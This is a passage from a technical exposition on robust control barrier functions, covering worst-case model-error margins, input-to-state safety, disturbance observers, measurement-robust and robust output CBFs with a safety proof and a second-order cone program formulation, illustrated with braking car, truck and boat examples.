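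Hölder's inequality limits the damage that the unknown term can do. For any two vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$|\langle a, b\rangle| \le \|a\|_\star \|b\| ,$$

which follows directly from the definition of the dual norm. Take $a = \nabla h$ and let $b$ be the total model error. By the triangle inequality and the definition of the matrix norm,

$$\|(F-\hat F) + (G-\hat G)u\| \le \Delta_F + \Delta_G\|u\| .$$

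The true rate of change therefore satisfies

$$\dot h \ge \langle \nabla h,\, \hat F + \hat G u\rangle - \|\nabla h\|_\star\,(\Delta_F + \Delta_G\|u\|) .$$

Adding $\alpha(h)$ to the right-hand side gives the function

$$B(x,t,u) = \langle \nabla h,\, \hat F + \hat G u\rangle + \alpha(h) - \|\nabla h\|_\star\,(\Delta_F + \Delta_G\|u\|) .$$

If $B(x,t,u) \ge 0$, then $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ for every pair $F$, $G$ within the bounds, and the earlier invariance proof applies unchanged. When both errors are zero, $B \ge 0$ is the ordinary barrier inequality. The margin is the smallest that works for these bounds, because some admissible pair of errors attains the worst case.

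The drift error tightens the condition by the same amount whatever the controller does, but the input error is multiplied by $u$. If the brakes may be 20% weaker than in the model, the braking error is zero while the car coasts and up to 1 m/s² at a commanded 5 m/s². For the car at 20 m/s with $\Delta_G = 0.2$, each extra m/s² of braking raises the predicted $\dot h$ by 4 and the Euclidean margin by about 0.8, so braking still helps. With $\Delta_G = 1$, the brakes might do nothing, so braking harder would not improve the guaranteed rate.

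Subtracting the margin does not by itself make an unsuitable $h$ safe. On the boundary at 20 m/s, the best admissible input, full braking, gives $B \approx -4.1$. So $p - v^2/10$ is a valid CBF for the model but not a robust one, and the designer needs a smaller $C$. The natural candidate is $p - v^2/8$, which assumes the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². It keeps the car safe but narrowly fails the test on the boundary at 20 m/s, with $B \approx -0.1$. It fails because a norm bound allows errors in every direction, including errors in $\dot p = -v$, which is the definition of speed and cannot be wrong.

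A more detailed description of the uncertainty avoids this loss. Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, consider actuators whose error, plotted against the command, lies between two straight lines through the origin. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, assume the form of the equations is known and only parameters such as friction or inertia are uncertain, each within an interval.

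With several inputs, the term $\Delta_G\|u\|$ turns the safety filter's linear constraint into a conic one, and the resulting programs are still convex but slower to solve than quadratic programs. If each parameter lies in an interval, the filter could instead impose the barrier inequality at every corner of the box of possible values, but ten parameters give 1,024 corners. Cohen and colleagues replace the search for the worst parameters with its dual, a maximization problem with the same optimal value. The filter can then choose the input and the dual variables together in one quadratic program, which describes the ten-parameter box by its 20 faces.

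Wide intervals still make the controller cautious, so Cohen and colleagues shrink them while the system runs. Their method discards parameter values inconsistent with the recorded motion, and it never discards the true values as long as its tolerance covers the errors in the data. In a simulated system with two state variables and four uncertain parameters, the controller with fixed intervals kept the state well away from the boundary of $C$. When the intervals were updated, the path soon resembled the one produced with an exact model, even though the final intervals were still fairly wide.

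In principle, a designer gives up little by looking only for robust CBFs, according to *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Under additional conditions, every continuously differentiable function that describes a robustly invariant set is a robust CBF.

### Accepting a slightly larger set

Kolathaya and Ames ask for less. They suppose that the controller orders $k(x)$ and the machine receives $k(x) + d(t)$, where $d$ is an unknown disturbance of size at most $\delta$. A system is input-to-state safe (ISSf) if some larger set

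$$C_\delta = \{x : h(x) + \rho(\delta) \ge 0\}$$

is forward invariant, where $\rho$ is increasing and $\rho(0) = 0$. The state may leave $C$, but only by an amount that depends on the disturbance. An ISSf-CBF is a function $h$ for which the controller can guarantee

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h) - \iota(\|d\|)$$

for some increasing function $\iota$ with $\iota(0) = 0$.

A simple change to the filter achieves this. With $q = G^\top \nabla h$ for the effect of the input on the margin, as before, the controller must satisfy

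$$\langle \nabla h,\, F + Gu \rangle \ge -\alpha(h) + \frac{\|q\|^2}{\varepsilon_0}$$

for a chosen constant $\varepsilon_0 > 0$. Kolathaya and Ames first use $\varepsilon_0 = 1$. The disturbance lowers $\dot h$ by at most $\|q\|\delta$, and completing the square gives

$$\frac{\|q\|^2}{\varepsilon_0} - \|q\|\delta = \left(\frac{\|q\|}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}} - \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}\,\delta}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{\varepsilon_0\delta^2}{4} \ge -\frac{\varepsilon_0\delta^2}{4} .$$

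So $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h) - \varepsilon_0\delta^2/4$, however large $q$ is. For $\alpha(r) = \gamma r$, the invariant set is

$$C_\delta = \left\{x : h(x) \ge -\frac{\varepsilon_0\delta^2}{4\gamma}\right\} .$$

In the example with $x^2$, the correction changes the input from 0 to $-x^2$. With $d = 1$, the theorem guarantees $x \le 2.25$, and in fact the state at $x = 2$ now moves back into the safe set at a rate of 14.

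The filter doesn't use $\delta$, which is needed only to work out how far the state can stray. However, the theory covers only disturbances that act through the input. The slope and the worn brakes qualify because both change the car's acceleration. The theory doesn't cover a gust that pushes a vehicle in a direction its actuators cannot, whereas $\Delta_F$ covers errors in any direction.

The guarantee is for the enlarged set $C_\delta$ and in general not for $C$, as *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) stresses in a study of controllers that use estimated states. A designer who knows $\delta$ can still keep the state inside $C$ by designing for a smaller set whose enlarged version fits inside $C$, as Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*. The guarantee is then much the same as that of a robust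 CBF.

A small $\varepsilon_0$ keeps $C_\delta$ close to $C$, but the correction then acts everywhere, including far from danger. Alan and colleagues let it fade as the margin grows, by replacing the constant with

$$\varepsilon(h) = \varepsilon_0 e^{\lambda h} .$$

Their proof works for any positive, continuously differentiable $\varepsilon$ that does not decrease with $h$, provided the inverse of $\alpha$ is also continuously differentiable. For $\alpha(r) = r$ the invariant set becomes

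$$\left\{x : h + \tfrac14\varepsilon_0 e^{\lambda h}\delta^2 \ge 0\right\} .$$

In the introductory example, $\delta = 3$ and $\|q\| = 1$. A constant $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$ adds a correction of 10 everywhere and guarantees $h \ge -0.225$. With $\varepsilon_0 = e^{-2}$ and $\lambda = 2$, the guaranteed lower bound on $h$ is slightly better, about $-0.20$, and the correction falls from 7.4 at the boundary to 1 at $h = 1$.

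### Trucks in simulation and on the road

Alan and colleagues tested the tunable version on a simulated truck following a vehicle that brakes from 15 m/s to a stop at up to 8 m/s². They designed the controller with a simple model in which the truck obeys acceleration commands instantly. The simulation used a much more detailed model that included the engine, gearbox, tyres and brakes, whose delays act as the disturbance. The function $h$ is the distance to the vehicle in front minus a safe distance that depends on both vehicles' speeds.

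With the ordinary CBF controller, the truck did not crash, but $h$ became negative. An ISSf controller with $\varepsilon_0 = 2.5$ also let the truck leave the safe set. With $\varepsilon_0 = 1.5$, the truck stayed safe but kept a much longer following distance even at constant speed, which would invite other drivers to cut in. The tunable controller, with $\varepsilon_0 = e^{-5}$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, kept $h$ positive without the longer following distance.

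The method then moved to a real heavy truck without a trailer, in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022). A human steered while the controller handled speed, and it received a recording of a hard-braking vehicle as if that vehicle were in front. The ordinary filter violated the distance requirement consistently, because the truck's actual acceleration lagged behind the command. The team measured the largest gap between the two, took a slightly larger value as $\delta$, and ran each ISSf setting three times. Four of the settings show the trade-off:

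| Setting | Guaranteed lower limit of $h$ | Extra distance at steady speed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.8$ | −40.5 m | 25.4 m |
| Constant, $\varepsilon_0 = 4$ | −202.5 m | 4.7 m |
| Tunable, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.8$, $\lambda = 0.25$ | −7.0 m | 4.3 m |
| Tunable, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.4$ | −4.4 m | 4.7 m |

With the last setting, $h$ stayed positive in the experiment, so the truck met the original requirement even though the guaranteed bound was only −4.4 m. A guarantee of −202.5 m is useless for a truck in traffic. The experiment supports the tunable form, but three runs with one braking profile cannot show that $\delta$ covers a wet road or a loaded trailer.

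### Estimating the error while the machine runs

Worst-case methods set the margin for the largest possible error, even when the actual error is small. A disturbance observer estimates the actual error by comparing the machine's motion with the model's prediction. The filter then needs a margin only for the error in that estimate.

In Daş and Murray (2022), *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, the observer estimates a single number, the effect $b$ of the disturbance on $\dot h$. Its estimate follows

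$$\dot{\hat b} = k\,(b - \hat b) ,$$

where $k$ is a gain that the designer chooses. The observer doesn't need to know $b$ for this, because an auxiliary variable lets it compute $\hat b$ from $h$ and the model. If $b$ changes at a rate of at most $r$, the estimation error is at most

$$M(t) = \sqrt{\left(e_0^2 - \frac{r^2}{k^2}\right)e^{-kt} + \frac{r^2}{k^2}} ,$$

where $e_0$ is the initial error. The bound settles at $r/k$. The filter adds the estimate to the predicted rate and subtracts the bound:

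$$\langle \nabla h,\, \hat F + \hat G u\rangle + \hat b - M \ge -\alpha(h) .$$

Daş and Murray simulated adaptive cruise control with a 1.8-second time gap and an oscillating disturbance of up to 0.2 g. This disturbance can change $\dot h$ by up to 3.5 m/s, so a worst-case filter would have to subtract that much. With their values $r = 2.22$ and $k = 100$, the observer's margin settles at about 0.02 m/s. The ordinary filter violated the time gap. An ISSf filter kept it but made the car follow farther back than necessary, while the observer-based filter kept it without the extra distance. The simulation had no sensor noise, though, and Daş and Murray warn that a high gain amplifies such noise.

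The controller in Wang and Xu's *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2023) keeps the state in a subset of $C$. This subset grows as the disturbance estimate improves, and a suitable choice of parameters brings it arbitrarily close to $C$. Their theorem requires bounds on both the disturbance and its rate of change. If the bound on the rate of change is unknown, a modified controller still provides input-to-state safety.

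The rate bound is the weak point because the error can change abruptly. When a car drives onto ice, it loses grip almost at once, and the estimate describes the dry road until the observer catches up. Errors in the input model are also difficult to estimate because they have no effect while the input is zero. No observer can detect worn brakes until the car brakes, and the error then changes as quickly as the braking. Daş, Wei and Burdick (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation*, address errors that depend on the input and the state, using an estimator that has its own error bound. They use the estimate either to cancel the disturbance or to tighten the barrier condition, and test both approaches in simulations of cruise control and a multirotor drone.

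### The same problem under each method

A boat near a quay makes the differences easy to compare. Let $h$ be the distance to the quay in metres, and let the controller set the boat's speed through the water, $u$, with positive values pointing away from the quay. An unknown current $d$ of at most 0.5 m/s adds to it, so $\dot h = u + d$. The skipper keeps steering towards the quay, so the filter always applies the lowest speed it permits. With $\alpha(r) = r$, the boat comes to rest at these distances:

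| Method | Lowest permitted $u$ | Still water | Current of 0.5 m/s towards the quay | Bound needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | $-h$ | 0 m | −0.5 m | none |
| Worst-case robust CBF | $-h + 0.5$ | 0.5 m | 0 m | size of the current |
| ISSf, $\varepsilon_0 = 4$ | $-h + 0.25$ | 0.25 m | −0.25 m | size, to compute the excess |
| Tunable ISSf, $\varepsilon_0 = 2$, $\lambda = 2$ | $-h + 0.5e^{-2h}$ | 0.28 m | 0 m | size, to compute the excess |
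| Observer, once the estimate is accurate | $-h - \hat d$ | 0 m | 0 m | size and rate of change |

A negative distance means the boat would have hit the quay. The worst-case filter prevents this but stops the boat half a metre short in still water. With $\varepsilon_0 = 2$, the constant ISSf filter would be identical to the worst-case filter, although the ISSf theorem would guarantee only $h \ge -0.125$. The tunable filter also does better than its guaranteed bound of about −0.10 m. The observer looks best in the table because the current is constant and the estimate has had time to settle.

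Lindemann and colleagues chose the worst-case approach for ROCBFs. It gives a guarantee for $C$ itself from the start and allows the error to change abruptly as long as it stays within the bounds. The drawback is that the machine always keeps the full margin, even if the model is right.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods try to do without a known bound. *A class of unified disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) includes an adaptive version that requires no information about the size of the disturbance. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) adds a term to the barrier inequality that grows without limit near the boundary:

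$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h) + \beta(1/h) .$$

Here $\beta$ is an increasing function. Close enough to the boundary, this term outweighs any bounded disturbance, so a state that starts inside $C$ stays inside.

The machine must still be able to deliver the required input. With $\beta(1/h) = 0.1/h$, the boat stops 15 cm from the quay in a 0.5 m/s current. In a 5 m/s current it would stop at 2 cm, but only by motoring away from the quay at 5 m/s. If its top speed is 2 m/s, it hits the quay. Without a bound on the disturbance, nobody can check in advance whether the actuators are strong enough.

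Other work therefore starts from the input limits. Backup CBFs apply the emergency-manoeuvre idea while the machine runs. They predict its path under a backup controller, such as full braking, to determine which inputs are safe now. A wrong model makes the prediction wrong. *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) corrects the prediction with a disturbance estimate that improves over time. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) handle unknown parameters in both the drift and the input model. Their estimators supply an error bound for each parameter, and a dual formulation like that of Cohen and colleagues keeps the filter a quadratic program. Both papers prove safety under input limits.

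For linear systems, *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) combines a disturbance observer with a worst-case margin for the remaining model error and derives a formula for the combined worst case.

Finding a suitable $h$ is a separate problem. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) searches among polynomials for the CBF with the largest robustness margin, which is useful when the designer doesn't know the disturbance in advance. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a controller trains against an opponent that chooses the disturbances. The paper objects that earlier robust methods, including ROCBFs, need a control-affine model and known error bounds to validate the result, even when they learn from data.

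## How does a robust output control barrier function handle estimated states as well?

The margins for model error still require the true state $x$, but a real filter receives only the output $y = Y(x)$. Suppose the car measures its distance to the wall with a laser rangefinder whose readings equal the true distance times a fixed factor $c$, and the engineer knows only that $c$ lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The sensor map is $Y(p) = cp$, and its inverse $X(y) = y/c$ recovers the distance exactly, so $X(Y(p)) = p$. Both functions depend on the unknown $c$, so the engineer uses the estimator $\hat X(y) = y$, which treats the reading as the true distance. Its error is at most about 5.3% of the reading, so $\Delta_X(y) = 0.053\,y$ is a valid bound. The bound is 2.1 m at a reading of 40 m and 0.5 m at 10 m.

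A dashboard camera fits the same scheme, with thousands of pixel values as the output. For each output to belong to only one state, there must in general be at least as many measured numbers as state variables. Besides a neural network, the estimator may be an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines a motion model with successive measurements. In every case the filter can only narrow the state down to the set

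$$\mathcal X(y) = \{x : \|\hat X(y) - x\| \le \Delta_X(y)\}.$$

### Why the estimate cannot stand in for the state

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, the rangefinder reads 40 m and $c = 1.05$. An ordinary filter with $h = p - v^2/10$ places the car exactly on the boundary of $C$ and brakes fully, which would stop the car just in time if the reading were correct. But the wall is actually 38.1 m away, so the car hits it at about 4.4 m/s.

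The error also affects braking earlier. At a true distance of 60 m with $\gamma = 0.5$, the car should brake at 2.5 m/s². Because the rangefinder reads 63 m, the filter commands only about 2.1 m/s². The effect is the same as if the filter had used the true distance and the brakes had delivered too little deceleration. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* uses this equivalence to treat an error in the estimate as an error in the applied input.

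In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) describe a real four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. In one run with an ordinary CBF, the robot hit an obstacle that was still farther ahead according to its estimate.

### The measurement-robust condition

The forerunner of the ROCBF is the measurement-robust CBF (MR-CBF), which Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced for cameras and other learned sensors. It assumes exact dynamics and unlimited inputs. Write $\hat x = \hat X(y)$ for the estimate, $q = G^\top\nabla h$ for the effect of the input on the margin, as before, and

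$$\sigma_0(x) = \langle \nabla h(x), F(x)\rangle + \alpha(h(x))$$

for the amount by which zero input meets the barrier inequality. The inequality at the true state is then $\sigma_0(x) + \langle q(x), u\rangle \ge 0$.

The filter can evaluate this expression only at $\hat x$. Lipschitz constants limit how much the answer can differ at $x$. Let $L_0$ be the sum of the Lipschitz constants of $\langle\nabla h, F\rangle$ and $\alpha(h)$, and let $L_q$ be the constant of $q$. For any fixed input $u$, moving from $\hat x$ to $x$ changes $\sigma_0$ by at most $L_0\|\hat x - x\|$ and $\langle q, u\rangle$ by at most $L_q\|\hat x - x\|\,\|u\|$. Since $\|\hat x - x\| \le \Delta_X(y)$, the barrier inequality holds at the true state whenever

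$$\sigma_0(\hat x) + \langle q(\hat x), u\rangle - \Delta_X(y)\,\bigl(L_0 + L_q\|u\|\bigr) \ge 0 .$$

Dean and colleagues call $h$ an MR-CBF if, for every output that a state in $C$ can produce, some input meets this condition with strict inequality. By their safety theorem, any locally Lipschitz controller that satisfies the condition keeps the true state in $C$. The definition is slightly more general because it subtracts $a(y) + b(y)\|u\|$ for any non-negative functions $a$ and $b$. The theorem uses $a = L_0\Delta_X$ and $b = L_q\Delta_X$.

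For the car at speeds up to 25 m/s, with $\gamma = 0.5$, the constants are $L_0 \approx 3.55$ and $L_q = 0.2$. If the car's estimated distance from the wall is 60 m, its estimated speed is 20 m/s, and $\Delta_X = 0.5$, the required braking rises from 2.5 to about 3.0 m/s².

### How large an error can a given function tolerate?

The MR-CBF condition is stricter than the ordinary one, so a valid CBF may fail it. Dean and colleagues turned this around and asked how accurate the estimate must be for a given $h$ to pass. Their theorem states that $h$ is an MR-CBF if, at every state $x$ in $C$, the error bound is smaller than

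$$\bar\varepsilon(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\|q(x)\|}{2L_q},\ \frac{\sigma_0(x)}{2L_0}\right\}.$$

The proof starts with the condition at the estimate $\hat x$. An input of size $s$ in the best direction adds $s\|q(\hat x)\|$ to the condition but increases the required margin by $s L_q\Delta_X$. If $\|q(\hat x)\| > L_q\Delta_X$, increasing the input adds more to the condition than to the margin, so a large enough input satisfies the condition. Otherwise zero input is the best choice, and it works only if $\sigma_0(\hat x) > L_0\Delta_X$. So the error must be smaller than $\|q(\hat x)\|/L_q$ or smaller than $\sigma_0(\hat x)/L_0$.

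This test depends on $\hat x$, which varies with the sensor. To get a test that depends only on the true state, the proof uses the Lipschitz constant again to show that $\|q(x)\| \le \|q(\hat x)\| + L_q\Delta_X$. If $\|q(x)\| > 2L_q\Delta_X$, then $\|q(\hat x)\| > L_q\Delta_X$. The factor of two comes from this step, and the same argument applies to $\sigma_0$.

In the car example, $\|q\| = v/5$ and $L_q = 1/5$, so the tolerance from braking is $v/2$. If the car is on the boundary of $C$ at a true speed of 1 m/s and the speed estimate may be off by 0.5 m/s, the estimate could be 0.5 m/s. The filter must then allow for every speed between 0 and 1 m/s, and at 0 the brakes have no effect on the margin. The error counts twice because the estimate can be 0.5 m/s below the true speed, and the range of speeds the filter must consider extends another 0.5 m/s below the estimate.

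At standstill on the boundary, $q$ and $\sigma_0$ are both zero, and so is the tolerance. Therefore, $p - v^2/10$ is not an MR-CBF with a constant positive error bound. The function $\gamma_1 p - v$ from the higher-order construction avoids this problem because braking affects it equally at every speed, so $L_q = 0$ and the tolerance is unlimited.

However, the theorem does not account for the limits of real brakes. For $p - v^2/10$ at 20 m/s, it allows any estimation error below 10, in a norm that combines metres and metres per second. But even with an error bound of 5, a car whose estimated state lies on the boundary at that speed would have to brake at more than 12 m/s².

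Dean and colleagues also used the theorem to decide where to collect training data for the estimator. They model its error at a state as at most $\kappa r + s/\sqrt N$. Here $N$ is the number of training examples within distance $r$ of the state, $\kappa$ reflects how strongly the sensor distorts distances between states, and $s$ reflects the noise in the recorded states. The error stays below the tolerance if

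$$N > \frac{s^2}{(\bar\varepsilon(x) - \kappa r)^2},$$

provided that $\bar\varepsilon(x) > \kappa r$. Halving the difference $\bar\varepsilon - \kappa r$ quadruples the number of examples needed. A camera that guides the braking car would need far more images at low speeds than at high ones. This error model is a simplification. For the simple averaging estimator that motivates it, the underlying bound holds with high probability for one output at a time, and extending it to all outputs at once is harder.

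### The exact condition for a robust output CBF

Lindemann and colleagues drop the assumption of exact dynamics and define a stricter form of invariance, which they call robust output controlled forward invariance. It requires a single control law $u = U(y,t)$ to keep every trajectory that starts in $C$ inside $C$ for all time, for every $F$, $G$ and $X$ within the error bounds.

A sufficient condition for staying in $C$ follows directly from the barrier inequality. For every output and time, some input must satisfy it for every combination of state and dynamics that the data allow:

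$$\sup_{u\in U}\ \inf_{x\in\mathcal X(y)}\ \inf_{f,\,g}\ \langle\nabla h(x),\, f + g u\rangle + \alpha(h(x)) \ \ge\ 0 .$$

Here $f$ ranges over all vectors within $\Delta_F(x,t)$ of $\hat F(x,t)$, and $g$ over all matrices within $\Delta_G(x,t)$ of $\hat G(x,t)$. The supremum comes first because the controller must choose an input without knowing the true state and dynamics.

For fixed $x$, $f$ and $g$, this is a linear constraint on $u$, like the one in the ordinary filter. But $\mathcal X(y)$ contains infinitely many states, so the input must satisfy infinitely many constraints. To check a proposed input, the filter would have to find the state in $\mathcal X(y)$ where the expression is smallest, and repeat this search at every control step. Since $h$, its gradient and the dynamics may all be nonlinear in $x$, the expression can have many local minima, and a solver can stop at one that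 isn't the global minimum.

Rober and colleagues timed a 2026 filter called the Duality CBF, which imposes the barrier inequality on a set of possible states. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables, the filter took 45 ms per step, compared with about 0.5 ms for an ordinary CBF. They also point out that different possible states may require opposite inputs, while the filter can apply only one. If a robot heads straight for a pillar and its sideways position is uncertain, it should steer left in some of the possible states and right in others.

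### Replacing the search with a margin

The ROCBF removes the infima in two steps. The function $B$ from the treatment of model error already contains the worst case over $f$ and $g$:

$$B(x,t,u) = \langle \nabla h,\, \hat F + \hat G u\rangle + \alpha(h) - \|\nabla h\|_\star\,(\Delta_F + \Delta_G\|u\|) .$$

The remaining step is to ensure that $B(x,t,u) \ge 0$ for all $x$ in $\mathcal X(y)$. Let $\mathrm{Lip}_B(y,t,u)$ be the Lipschitz constant of $B$ in $x$ over $\mathcal X(y)$, with $t$ and $u$ fixed. Every state in $\mathcal X(y)$ is within $\Delta_X(y)$ of the estimate, so $B$ at that state is at most $\mathrm{Lip}_B(y,t,u)\,\Delta_X(y)$ lower than at the estimate.

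A twice continuously differentiable function $h$ is an ROCBF if, for some locally Lipschitz extended class K function $\alpha$,

$$\sup_{u\in U}\ B(\hat X(y),t,u) - \mathrm{Lip}_B(y,t,u)\,\Delta_X(y)\ \ge\ 0$$

for all times $t$ and all outputs $y$ in an open set $\mathcal Y$. This set must contain every output that a state in $C$ can produce. Two derivatives of $h$ are enough to make its gradient, and hence $B$, locally Lipschitz. The safe inputs for an output are those that satisfy the inequality:

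$$U_s(y,t) = \{u \in U : B(\hat X(y),t,u) - \mathrm{Lip}_B(y,t,u)\,\Delta_X(y) \ge 0\}.$$

The filter now evaluates $B$ at one point. The Lipschitz margin is conservative because it is computed as if $B$ had its steepest slope in the worst direction all the way to the edge of $\mathcal X(y)$. When the error is small, the margin is only slightly larger than necessary. For the car with exact dynamics, full braking, an estimate of 60 m and 20 m/s, and $\Delta_X = 0.5$, the true worst case lowers $B$ by 1.04 m/s, and the Lipschitz margin is 1.06 m/s. The gap widens for larger errors and for functions that curve more strongly.

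### Proof of the safety theorem

Lindemann and colleagues prove that every trajectory that starts in $C$ stays in $C$ as long as it exists, provided that $h$ is an ROCBF and the control law $U(y,t)$ always takes values in $U_s(y,t)$, is continuous in $y$, and is piecewise continuous in $t$.

**From the estimate to the true state.** At some moment, let $x$ be the true state, $\hat x = \hat X(y)$ the estimate and $u$ the input that the control law has chosen. Because $u \in U_s(y,t)$,

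$$B(\hat x,t,u) \ge \mathrm{Lip}_B(y,t,u)\,\Delta_X(y).$$

The true state lies in $\mathcal X(y)$, so $\Delta_X(y) \ge \|\hat x - x\|$. The definition of the Lipschitz constant then gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}_B\,\Delta_X(y) \ \ge\ \mathrm{Lip}_B\,\|\hat x - x\| \ \ge\ |B(\hat x,t,u) - B(x,t,u)| \ \ge\ B(\hat x,t,u) - B(x,t,u).$$

Together, the two lines give $B(\hat x,t,u) \ge B(\hat x,t,u) - B(x,t,u)$, so $B(x,t,u) \ge 0$. The input therefore satisfies the robust condition at the true state $x$, even though the controller computes it without using $x$.

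The margin in $B$ covers the largest amount by which the modeled rate of change of $h$ can exceed the true rate. So if $B(x,t,u) \ge 0$, the real machine satisfies the ordinary barrier inequality $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$.

The barrier inequality holds throughout the trajectory, so by the comparison lemma $h(x(t))$ never becomes negative and the state stays in $C$.

This proves that trajectories stay in $C$ as long as they exist, but robust output controlled forward invariance also requires them to exist for all time. The earlier example $\dot x = x^2$, with $h(x) = x$, satisfies the barrier inequality because the margin only grows, yet its trajectory from $x = 1$ goes to infinity within one second.

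If $C$ is compact (closed and bounded), this cannot happen. A trajectory can end after a finite time only by leaving every compact set inside the region where the equations hold, and the proof has just shown that it never leaves $C$. The trajectory therefore continues for all time, so $C$ is robustly output controlled forward invariant. The car's set is not compact, because the wall may be arbitrarily far away, but the car's trajectories still continue for all time because limited acceleration cannot produce infinite speed in finite time.

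The law $U$ only needs to be continuous, not Lipschitz. One starting state may therefore lead to several trajectories, and the proof covers each of them.

### Special cases

When all three error bounds are zero, $\hat X(y) = x$, $\hat F = F$ and $\hat G = G$. Both margins vanish, and the ROCBF condition becomes the ordinary CBF condition. Setting only some of the bounds to zero gives the conditions in between:

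| Nonzero error bounds | Margin subtracted from the ordinary condition | Resulting condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | CBF |
| $\Delta_F$, $\Delta_G$ | $\|\nabla h\|_\star(\Delta_F + \Delta_G\|u\|)$ | Robust CBF |
| $\Delta_X$ | $\mathrm{Lip}_B\,\Delta_X$ | MR-CBF, with a local Lipschitz constant |
| All three | Both margins | ROCBF |

The margins in the last row are not quite independent, because $B$ contains the margin for model error, and any variation in that margin between states affects $\mathrm{Lip}_B$. For the car, $\|\nabla h\|$ changes by at most 0.2 per m/s of speed, so a constant $\Delta_F$ of 0.5 raises $\mathrm{Lip}_B$ by at most 0.1. The effect is larger when the model is accurate in one region and poor in a neighbouring one, because $\Delta_F$ then rises steeply between them.

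### Two ways to write the Lipschitz term

The 2021 and 2024 versions of the ROCBF paper define $B$ identically but bound its variation differently. In the 2021 text, Lindemann and colleagues split it into a sum. $B_1$ collects everything that does not depend on the input. The modelled effect of the input, $B_2 = \hat G^\top\nabla h$, enters through its inner product with $u$, and the margin for errors in that effect, $B_3 = -\|\nabla h\|_\star\Delta_G$, enters multiplied by the size of $u$. Each of these functions has its own Lipschitz constant, and the condition subtracts

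$$\bigl(\mathrm{Lip}_{B_1} + \mathrm{Lip}_{B_2}\|u\|_\star + \mathrm{Lip}_{B_3}\|u\|\bigr)\,\Delta_X(y) .$$

The proof then bounds the three parts in turn. The 2024 text uses a single constant, $\mathrm{Lip}_B(y,t,u)$, for the whole function, which shortens the proof to the chain of inequalities above.

The single constant can also be much smaller than the sum of the separate constants, because changes in the separate parts may cancel. In the earlier car example, with exact dynamics, an estimate of 20 m/s and $\Delta_X = 0.5$, both methods give 3.1 when the car coasts. As the car brakes harder, the single constant falls while the sum rises. If the true speed is higher than estimated, the wall approaches faster, but each unit of braking also removes more of the stopping distance. Under full braking these effects cancel exactly, which leaves $B = \gamma h$ with a single constant of about 2.1,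 compared with a sum of 4.1.

In practice the advantage mostly disappears. Someone who is still searching for $h$ cannot know the Lipschitz constant of a function built from it. For learning, the 2024 paper therefore replaces $\mathrm{Lip}_B$ with a known upper bound and suggests

$$L_1 + L_2\|u\|_\star + L_3\|u\|$$

with sufficiently large constants. This is the 2021 form again, with chosen constants in place of computed ones.

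### The filter as a second-order cone program

As in the ordinary case, the safety filter looks for the safe input closest to a proposed input $k$. With Euclidean norms, which are their own duals, and the upper bound just given, the constraint takes the form

$$\rho + \langle \hat q, u\rangle \ \ge\ s\,\|u\| ,$$

where $\hat q = \hat G^\top\nabla h$ and

$$\rho = \langle\nabla h, \hat F\rangle + \alpha(h) - \|\nabla h\|\Delta_F - L_1\Delta_X, \qquad s = \|\nabla h\|\Delta_G + (L_2 + L_3)\Delta_X ,$$

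all evaluated at the estimate. The ordinary constraint is the case $s = 0$, which is linear in $u$. For $s > 0$ the right-hand side contains a square root of a sum of squares, and a quadratic program cannot handle that.

The second-order cone is the set of all pairs $(\tau, w)$ with $\tau \ge \|w\|$. If $w$ has two entries, the set looks like a filled, upright ice-cream cone. The filter's constraint requires the pair with $\tau = \rho + \langle\hat q, u\rangle$ and $w = su$ to lie in this cone. Both $\tau$ and $w$ are linear in $u$, apart from a constant. A second-order cone program (SOCP) minimizes a linear function subject to constraints of this kind.

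The filter's objective is quadratic, so it needs one more conversion, which Dean and colleagues spell out for MR-CBFs. Apart from a constant, $\tfrac12\|u-k\|^2$ equals $\tfrac12\|u\|^2 - \langle k,u\rangle$. The program introduces an extra variable $z$, minimizes $z - \langle k, u\rangle$ and requires $\|u\|^2 \le 2z$. This requirement also describes a cone, since it is equivalent to

$$\bigl\|(\sqrt2\,u,\ z-1)\bigr\| \le z + 1 .$$

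The resulting problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one and standard solvers find it reliably.

With two inputs, the safe inputs fill a half-plane when $s = 0$. As $s$ grows, the straight edge bends into one branch of a hyperbola, and the region narrows. Once $s$ exceeds $\|\hat q\|$, the region is the inside of an ellipse if $\rho$ is positive and empty if $\rho$ is negative. The uncertainty about the effect of the input then exceeds the effect itself, so a larger input no longer helps. For the car with $\Delta_G = 0.2$, $\Delta_X = 0.5$, $L_2 = 0.2$ and $L_3 = 0.04$, $s$ exceeds $\|\hat q\|$ at speeds below about 1.7 m/s.

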